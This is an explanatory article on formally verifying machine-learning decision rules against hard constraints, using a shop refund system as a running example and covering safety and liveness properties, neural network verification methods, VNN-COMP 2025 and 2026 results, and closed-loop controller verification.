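# Formal verification of machine-learning decision rules against hard constraints: what can and cannot be checked

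## What it means to check a decision rule against a hard constraint

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually done largely by software, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A failed proof attempt often yields a counterexample, which is an input on which the program violates the requirement. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification on hardware and software. Researchers would like the same assurance for decisions produced by machine learning.

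A *decision rule* maps an input or situation to a decision. It may be a trained neural network, an ordinary program, or a page of plain English that a language model follows. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a decision rule is usually called a *policy*. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every decision must satisfy, with no trade-off against performance. A *specification* is a constraint written in a formal language, precise enough for a machine to decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it.

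### A system that decides refunds

Suppose an online shop hands its refund decisions to a machine and imposes three constraints:

1. The price cap: a refund never exceeds the price the customer paid.
2. The identity rule: no refund goes out before an identity check.
3. The fairness rule: the shop treats its customers fairly.

Tests of AI agents already include rules like these. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, requires the agent to authenticate each customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) must pay exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised.

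The price cap concerns one decision at a time. Write $x$ for a request, $p(x)$ for the price paid and $f(x)$ for the refund. The specification is then $f(x) \le p(x)$ for every $x$. This is close to the standard problem in network verification, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

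where the precondition $P$ picks out the inputs that matter and the postcondition $Q$ picks out the acceptable outputs. (For the price cap, $Q$ has to mention the input too, because the ceiling moves with the price.) Their oldest benchmark is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its nine original properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

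The identity rule concerns the order of events, so it needs additional machinery, described below. The fairness rule has a worse problem because there is no agreed formula for it. Wing mentions group fairness, which compares outcomes across groups, and individual fairness, which compares similar people, and notes that some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. The refund system shows how easily they can conflict. Suppose it gives a full refund for requests made within 30 days of purchase and nothing afterwards. Two customers with identical requests get identical answers whatever their age. But if 90% of younger customers' requests and only 70% of older customers' requests arrive in time, the approval rates differ by the same amount, and the system fails any test that requires equal rates. A verifier can check either formula once someone has chosen which to use.

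The two readings also need different kinds of evidence. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls "same request, same answer" a relational specification, because checking it means comparing two or more runs of the rule. Equal approval rates are a property of a whole population of requests, so no single refund can violate them.

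### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Machine-learning designers mostly discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system does the wrong thing in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. Likewise, if a system loses 100 points for overpaying a refund but gains 150 for keeping an angry customer, the highest-scoring policy is to overpay to keep the customer.

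Raising the penalty helps up to a point. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Some non-smooth penalties do so at a finite coefficient, under extra regularity conditions. Large coefficients also make training noisier and the resulting behaviour too conservative, so a refund system trained that way might refuse almost everybody.

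Another common device is a limit on average cost. Wachi and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular formulations:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} \gamma^h\, c(s_h, a_h)\Big] \le \xi.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, $\gamma$ discounts later costs, and $\xi$ is the tolerated total. Suppose there is no discounting and the cost is the number of dollars refunded above the price. If the shop tolerates an average of one cent per refund, then 100,000 refunds can include a single overpayment of $1,000. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even an optimal policy can meet the aggregate limit while individual runs break the underlying condition.

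The hard version, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, state it, is that the probability of ever incurring a cost is zero:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\exists t:\ c(s_t) > 0\big] = 0.$$

The two formulations agree when the expected cost is exactly zero, because costs are never negative and the probability of violation must then be zero too. When the expected cost is above zero, the probability of at least one violation is still no greater than the expected number of violations, so an expected count of 0.01 per episode means at most a 1% chance of a violation in that episode. That may be good enough for wear on a robot's joints, but it is not a hard constraint.

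Training a system towards zero cost also does not prove that it has reached zero cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their training method converges to zero cost in finite models if a zero-cost policy exists. For the practical algorithm, they prove only that small enough steps improve the policy locally.

### Traces, safety and liveness

The same payment is allowed after an identity check and forbidden before it, so the identity rule has to be a statement about a *trace*, the sequence of states and actions that a running system produces. The standard treatment, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), models an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

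A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider make this exact by demanding that every violation be visible, and beyond repair, after finitely many steps:

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the trace $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. The identity rule fits. Once money has gone to an unchecked customer, nothing that happens later can mend the trace. (The term is narrower than ordinary talk of "AI safety", which covers almost any important requirement.)

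A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. An example is "The shop eventually pays every valid refund." A year's delay does not violate it, because the shop could still pay. Adding a 14-day deadline makes it a safety property, at least if the trace records dates, because a refund still unpaid after 14 days violates it whatever happens later.

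Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and someone writing a specification can include a liveness requirement by accident. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, the identity rule is naturally written as "no refund *until* an identity check". The standard "until" also requires that the check eventually take place. If a customer gives up before being checked or refunded, this violates the formula even though no one has broken the shop's rule.

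Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a logic in which a finite stretch of trace confirms a property, refutes it or leaves it open. For the identity rule without its liveness part, the verdict on one customer's conversation starts as open. It becomes permanently "refuted" if a refund comes first, or permanently "confirmed" if the check comes first. For "the shop eventually pays every valid refund", over an unending stream of requests, the verdict stays open forever.

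Whether a finite record can violate "eventually pays" depends on whether we treat it as complete or as the beginning of a longer record. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, treat a language-model agent's plan as a finite, complete sequence of actions, so under their approach a conversation that closes without a payment violates the rule. Amjad and colleagues prefer infinite traces for monitoring because the system keeps running after the observation ends.

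### The same refund rule in three forms

Suppose first that the rule is a trained network that takes a list of numbers, such as the price, the days since purchase and a code for the reason, and returns an amount. Singh and colleagues model such a network as a pure function $f$, meaning that once the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the input. Whether the network obeys the price cap is then an exact mathematical question about $f$. The identity rule is harder to express because $f$ does not record earlier events. The designer can add an input that equals 1 after a successful identity check and 0 before it, and require $f(x) = 0$ whenever that input is 0. A proof of this requirement covers only the network, so the designer must also verify the software that sets the input.

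If the rule is a program, verification covers every trace its code can produce. A line such as `refund = min(requested, price_paid)` may be enough to enforce the price cap, because the minimum can't exceed `price_paid`. For the identity rule, a verifier has to show that every path through the code to the payment step includes a successful identity check.

Now suppose the rule is a sentence: "Confirm who the customer is, then refund no more than they paid." The behaviour comes from the language model that reads the sentence, the method for sampling the model's output, and the tools it can call. For fixed weights and a fixed sampling method, this system is still a definite mathematical object, and Singh and colleagues count generated text among the outputs of their $f$. But the condition is difficult to state because the input is a string of text, and no particular coordinate holds the price.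 Singh and colleagues observe that properties covering all inputs are hard to formulate for language, because the individual features a network processes there have no clear meaning.

One way round this is to check something more structured, such as the model's call to a payment tool, where the amount and payment method are separate fields. In *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench, part of the company policy is already code. For example, a payment ID missing from the customer's profile produces an error. But the airline's baggage allowances exist only in the written policy, so the agent must work out the number of paid bags itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grades ways of specifying safety from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. Natural language interpreted by a black-box AI system is level 2, and hand-written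 formal specifications of limited properties, which would include the price cap and the identity rule, are level 3.

### What a verifier can return

Given such an object and a specification, a verifier returns one of three answers, which *The Verification Problem*, an online guide to network verification, labels verified, falsified and unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a constraint as satisfied when a violation is possible. It is *complete* if it proves every true property, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Singh and colleagues describe the best network verifiers as incomplete in general, meaning that they can fail to prove a property that holds, although any property they do prove is true of the network. Ordinary testing can falsify a constraint by finding one bad refund, but it can verify one only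 by running through every possible input.

### Before deployment, at each decision, and afterwards

A decision rule can be checked before deployment, against all the decisions it could make, or during use, against each decision as it arises. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A customer who paid for a tablet by gift card returns it and wants the $989.70 refund sent to a Mastercard, but the written policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the profile. A gate between the model and the shop's database intercepts proposed actions that break the policy and returns the reason to the model. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly enforces the sequence of actions. When the model starts to request order details for an unauthenticated user, the system steers it to authenticate the user first.

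A check on the record comes after the decision. In *trajectory-judge*, language-model judges compare an agent's conduct with eight written rules. The record needs to be the full trace, because a judge that sees only a correct final refund cannot tell whether the identity check came before it.

Dantas and colleagues note that a run-time check cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated, and that a check after execution cannot prevent harm. Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards, while the rest have no defined time. "Before" here means before a particular plan runs, so such a check establishes less than a proof about every plan the rule might produce. The timing of a check also limits which constraints it can cover. A gate that checks one refund at a time can enforce the price cap, and if it also stores the conversation, it can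 enforce the identity rule. Checking for equal approval rates would require the whole record, or a model of who asks for refunds.

### The conditional form of every guarantee

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to any verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. Wing writes the resulting claim as $E, M \models P$, meaning that in environment $E$ the system $M$ satisfies $P$. With the range of inputs spelled out, every guarantee has this form:

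> Given these inputs, this environment model and this specification, no violation occurs.

An *environment model* is a formal description of how the world responds to the system's actions. The price cap barely needs one, because it compares an output with a number in the input. But that number comes from a database, and if the entry is wrong, the shop can overpay even though the theorem is true. The identity rule depends more on the world. A proof can establish that a successful check precedes every refund, but a thief who knows a customer's name and zip code would pass the check in τ²-Bench. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate inputs to outputs from properties that relate inputs to *outcomes*. The second kind requires an environment model.

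Engineers often deliberately include more behaviour in the environment model than could really occur. Seshia and colleagues explain that this produces spurious bug reports, possibly too many for the verification to be useful in a setting as messy as city traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model's chance of error is at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

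Researchers pursue such guarantees in three main ways. Some try to prove the learned rule correct before deployment. Others leave the rule unchanged and check or restrict each decision at run time. They use monitors, which check the trace for violations, or shields, which block actions after which the system could no longer be kept safe. A third group translates written rules into logic and uses a solver to check decisions against them. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether the formula means the same as the written rule, and whether a proof still holds for the deployed system and the world around it. Undecidability theorems show that no algorithm can settle every question about program behaviour, but the two sides also disagree about how much this rules out.

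## The view that the learned rule itself should be proved correct

Suppose the online shop runs a million past requests through its refund network and finds no overpayment. If future requests come from the same distribution, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a million will break the price cap. But a customer hunting for a loophole will send requests that don't come from that distribution. A proof for the region "price between $0 and $1,000, bought within the last year, any reason code" covers every request in it, including those nobody has thought to try.

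The main argument for proving the rule correct before deployment is certification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes formal guarantees as essential for certifying safety-critical systems. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the competition with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, needs high-assurance design and verification methods to get safety-critical functions approved by the certification authorities.

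The contest also shows how badly sampling can mislead. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "verified" if it finds no violation. It gave that verdict 1,122 times in the main track in 2025. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in judging other tools' counterexamples, 382 of those verdicts counted as wrong. (SobolBox's author openly calls them "high-confidence but unsound".)

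### Exact encodings

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The constraint is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5:

$$\forall x \in [0,1]^2:\ y \le 1.5.$$

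A human can see that $y$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its maximum is 1 and the constraint holds. A verifier has to derive this bound without using the fact that $y$ is a distance.

An exact method searches for a counterexample. It writes down the network, the input region and the *negated* constraint $y > 1.5$, then passes the lot to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Writing $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_1$ for the first ReLU's output, the encoding of that unit is

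$$(z_1 \ge 0 \wedge h_1 = z_1)\ \vee\ (z_1 \le 0 \wedge h_1 = 0).$$

Two units with two cases each make four combinations, and each combination is easy to check because everything within it is linear. If the first unit is on and the second off, $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If the second is on and the first off, $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. Both can be on, or both off, only when $x_1 = x_2$, and then $y = 0$. No combination allows $y > 1.5$, so the conditions are unsatisfiable and the constraint is proved. If the constraint had been $y \le 0.9$, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

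Mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers, does the same job with an on/off variable $\delta$ for each unit:

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le z - l(1-\delta),\quad h \le u\,\delta,\quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are known limits on $z$ (−1 and 1 in the example). Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $h = z$, and $\delta = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver maximises $y$ under these conditions and gets 1.

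The difficulty is that a network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Good solvers skip most of them, but they need a method for identifying which ones to skip.

### Cheaper bounds, and what to do when they fail

Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. This takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times. In the example, both inputs lie in $[0,1]$, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ both lie in $[-1,1]$. Each ReLU output then lies in $[0,1]$, and their sum lies in $[0,2]$. Because 2 is above 1.5, the answer is "unknown". The bound is loose because the method doesn't track that the two units receive opposite numbers and so can't both output 1.

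Linear relaxation keeps track of such relationships by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If $z$ can be anywhere between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

(The mixed-integer encoding gives the same line if $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1.) With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the right-hand side is $(z+1)/2$, and adding the two units gives

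$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel and the constraint is proved.

When a network subtracts a ReLU, an upper bound on the output needs a line below the ReLU. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works, but the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. For example, let $t(x) = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, which rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives $t \le x$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $t \le 1 - x$, both of which allow values up to 1. Setting $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives $t \le \tfrac12$, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in both 2025 and 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent.

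Even the best lines often leave a gap. Branch and bound closes it by splitting the problem. In the example, one can split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Where it is positive, the first unit is $x_1 - x_2$ and the second is 0, so $y \le 1$ without any approximation. The other half is symmetrical. Alternatively, one can cut each input's range in half. Plain intervals then give $y \le 1$ on each of the four resulting squares.

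The general procedure is to bound the rule's output over a region of inputs, discard the region if the bound proves that the constraint holds there, stop if a counterexample turns up, and otherwise split the region and repeat. For ReLU networks this is complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because the units have only finitely many on/off patterns to check.

Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of every pixel in a large photograph would create too many cases to check, so verifiers for large ReLU networks usually split on whether each unit is on or off. NeuralSAT, another contest entrant, adds a technique from logic solvers. When some combination of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, it records that combination and skips every later branch that contains it.

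The 2026 contest indicates how much splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one entrant, SuperSimple, as a deliberately minimal tool that tries an attack, then linear relaxation, and then stops. SuperSimple proved 54 properties on the aircraft collision networks, while the leading tools, which split, proved 139.

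### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

There are 45 of those aircraft networks, known as ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and outputs scores for five possible turn advisories. Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of them in 2017 with an SMT solver called Reluplex. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. Three tools solved all of them in 2025, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

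Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the on/off pattern of a counterexample, a linear program can quickly confirm that a real input produces it. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

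The encoding of that condition writes true as 1 and false as 0. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ then equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. The inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up the tents $t(x)$ from above, one per variable, and the query requires this sum to be zero or less. Each tent is zero only at its two ends, so every input must be either true or false. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows such a method.

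The contest includes a set of problems built in nearly this way, called SAT ReLU. Half of its 100 puzzles have a solution and half don't, and since the answers are known beforehand, the set also catches bugs in verifiers. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, which means up to $2^{100}$ assignments. Three tools still solved all 100 in 2025. NP-completeness implies that some networks will defeat every known method, but it tells a designer very little about whether the network in hand is one of them. (The question is at least decidable, which is more than can be said for programs in general.)

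### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Some learned rules are easy to verify completely. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed output. If the shop's refund rule is a tree, the verifier compares the refund at each leaf with the lowest price that can reach it, so a tree with 1,000 leaves needs 1,000 comparisons. A leaf that pays $50 for prices from $50 to $80 respects the price cap. A leaf that pays $60 over the same range violates it, because a customer who paid $55 would get $60 back.

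Most practitioners prefer ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many trees, because they usually predict better. No single leaf of an ensemble determines the refund, so the verifier has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are $8^{100} = 2^{300}$ combinations, as many as the on/off patterns of an ACAS Xu network. A solver can discard many of them as contradictory, such as when one tree's leaf needs a price under $50 and another's needs a price over $80. But the worst case is as bad as for networks. For each condition in a 3-SAT puzzle, a small tree can output 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of $m$ such trees, one for each condition, can reach $m$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

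### What the 2025 competition measured

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP verification competition every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams fix their tools' settings before they see the final problems, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses must therefore be right at least 15 times out of 16 to avoid losing points overall. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it.

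Seven tools finished in 2025, on 25 benchmarks. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. In the main track of 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4, CORA with 987.2, NNV with 796.4, nnenum with 740.3 and SobolBox with 593.3. The table below gives the results for α,β-CROWN. "Solved" means proved or refuted, and the last column counts penalised answers from all seven tools under the stricter of two scoring rules.

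| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Solved | Unsolved | Penalised answers, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision advice | 13k | 186 | 0 | 1 |
| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 1k–4k | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| cGAN | image generation | 500k–68M | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5M–3.8M | 129 | 71 | 4 |
| Collins RUL | remaining life of aircraft parts | 60k–262k | 62 | 0 | 0 |
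| CORA | image classification | 575k–1.1M | 153 | 27 | 0 |
| Dist Shift | distorted handwritten digits | 342k–855k | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 203k | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| MalBeWare | malware classification | 102k–1.5M | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | indoor objects, moving camera | 466k–7.4M | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | databases and video streaming | 33k–37M | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4k | 1,080 | 0 | 22 |
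| SAT ReLU | logic puzzles | 100–35k | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| SoundnessBench | hidden counterexamples | 1.7M | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6M | 175 | 25 | 1 |
| TLL Verify | two-level lattice networks | 17k–67M | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| CCTSDB | traffic-sign detection | 100k | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | network with 1.2M inputs | 1.8M | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
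| ml4acopf | power-grid limits | 4k–680k | 63 | 6 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | hardened versions of old problems | 13k–625k | 171 | 49 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | recognition with binary weights | 905k–1.8M | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | photo classification | 138M | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | vision transformers | 68k–76k | 125 | 75 | 0 |
| YOLO | object detection | unclear | 61 | 11 | 0 |

The winner solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. But solving an instance often means showing that the network violates the property. The tools together solved 43 traffic-sign instances, all by refuting the property.

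The last column understates the errors. Every SoundnessBench instance has a counterexample, which the proposers hid from standard attacks, so "verified" is always wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these instances as verified and CORA 18, and both received points for it. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of 200 instances as verified, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of the 190 must be wrong. For larger networks, NNV includes a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. NNV came first on that benchmark with no penalty under the strict rule, but last with 19 penalties under the more tolerant rule. The organisers introduced the tolerant rule because rounding differences between machines had made some genuine-looking counterexamples fail on replay.

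A "verified" result from one of these tools is strong evidence, but it depends on the tool's code being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" result usually comes with nothing to check, so the organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs.

### Why size alone says little about difficulty

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. It left 75 of 200 instances unsolved for the vision transformers, which have only about 70,000 parameters.

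How far the input may vary explains much of this. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. Most ReLU units then stay on, or stay off, over the whole region, and a unit that never switches is a linear function, which needs neither relaxation nor splitting. The difficulty therefore depends on how many units can switch. ReluSplitter shows this by rewriting an existing network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more units that can switch, which makes the property harder to prove.

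Transformers pose a further problem because an attention layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and applies the softmax function, which involves exponentials and division. These operations can't be split into a finite list of linear cases, so the verifier has to approximate curved surfaces.

The results also depend on the choice of problems. The transformer benchmark excludes every image for which an attack found a counterexample or a basic bound already gave a proof. The remaining 200 are all difficult cases, so 62.5% does not estimate how often a small transformer can be verified on a typical image.

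At the other extreme, the stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU uses a network with 275 parameters. In 2026 PyRAT, which came third overall, found 8 counterexamples in 80 attempts and proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN solved all 80. A good general-purpose tool can fail on a tiny network if the property spans a large region and needs tight bounds everywhere.

### The 2026 results, transformers and language

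In 2026 the contest grew to 13 ranked tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 main-track instances (94%) with one penalised answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no penalised answers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, but avoiding penalties on one set of problems doesn't prove that Vibecheck's code is sound.

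Other tools did worse in this respect. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on safeNLP. Agate, a newcomer, received 955, partly because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples.

The winner solved 160 instances on CIFAR-100, up from 129, and 123 on the vision transformers, down from 125. A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer instances as verified, but this is weak evidence of progress. Kaulen and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the transformer benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its proposers had filtered out nearly all instances with known counterexamples. A program that always printed "verified" would probably score just as well. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

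These are also very small transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a variant that is easier to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. No language model appears in the contest, but Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper by the NeuralSAT developers on work towards bounding the outputs of large GPT models.

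SafeNLP is the contest's closest benchmark to language. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, a question that EU law requires the chatbot to answer truthfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The proposers then generate variants of the sentence with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and draw the smallest box that contains the lists for all these variants. The verifier has to show that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives the same answer throughout the box.

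In 2026 the two best tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof here covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, and another paraphrase might fall outside the box. A refutation might rest on a point in the box that no sentence maps to. The shop's rule is a page of English that a large model follows, and no current tool comes close to proving "this model never refunds more than the price" over all possible conversations.

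### Which properties have been proved

Most of the proofs concern local robustness. Given an image $x$, the network must keep its answer for every image $x'$ whose pixels all differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x).$$

For the vision transformers, $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, one step of brightness per pixel. Each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, not the next photograph the camera takes. The price cap needs a much stronger guarantee because it should hold for all requests.

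Networks can be trained to make such proofs easier, but this makes them less accurate. A 2026 benchmark uses six of the best networks trained this way. On the standard CIFAR-10 image set with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, one of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and 66.0% are both correctly classified and provably robust. α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A wider version of the same network is more accurate (85.4%), but a smaller share of images is provably robust (60.3%) and more than twice as many time out. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the provable share is only about 35%.

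Other properties look more like business rules. Monotonicity requires that a larger input produce a larger output, which makes sense for a network that estimates how many database records match a query. Verifiers have proved it for such networks, but in 2026 they refuted all 50 of a new set of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu. Output-range properties require the output to stay within set limits when the inputs do. The Collins networks, for instance, must predict a remaining life within an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings.

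The price cap is close to this family, except that its limit varies with the input. LinearizeNN addresses the same difficulty by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The shop could do the same and then seek a proof that refund minus price is never positive. Current tools could easily handle this for a modest ReLU network with a handful of numerical inputs.

The power-grid benchmark comes closer to physical constraints. A network predicts how to run a grid cheaply, and the verifier checks that the prediction respects the power balance, the thermal limits of the lines, the limits of each generator and the permitted voltages. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 such properties and refuted 6. However, the properties allow some violation of these constraints, so a proof doesn't mean that the grid stays within its legal limits. The proposers adjusted the permitted violation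 and the size of the disturbance according to whether a simple attack could break the property.

Other proofs establish stability, meaning that a controlled system settles down instead of drifting off. The usual method is to find a function $V$ of the system's state that keeps decreasing as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. For LSNC-ReLU, the verifier checks that $V$ decreases throughout a ring-shaped region of a small drone's states. In both years, 68 of the 80 properties held and 12 failed. The drone model is a small network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations themselves.

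### Controllers in a closed loop

A network whose outputs affect its later inputs can be unsafe even if each output is correct for its input. For example, it may give sensible collision-avoidance advice in every situation and still guide two aircraft into a collision over ten seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition on this harder problem, in which a network steers a simulated physical system.

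The tools compute *reachable sets*. They start with the set of all possible initial states, bound the controller's outputs over that set, and use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later. They repeat this step until the time limit. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. However, each step adds some approximation error, which enlarges the set that the next step starts from.

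In 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, with controllers of at most about a thousand neurons. All four proved that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, and none needed more than about three seconds of computing time. Three tools showed that an airplane controller violates its specification. For a drone with 12 state variables, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller reaches the right height and stays there. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

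Two benchmarks were hard to verify. In one, a spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the docking target. Simulations look fine, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool has a proof for the full set of starting states. In the other, a cart has to balance a pole and correct its course 50 times a second, so errors can build up over many steps. CORA could verify it only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, leaving under 3% of the original volume. Overall, the list of proved and refuted cases was essentially the same as in 2025.

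Training also had a large effect on verification time. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training accounted for uncertainty about the state. Designers who want a proof are therefore better off planning for it before they train the network.

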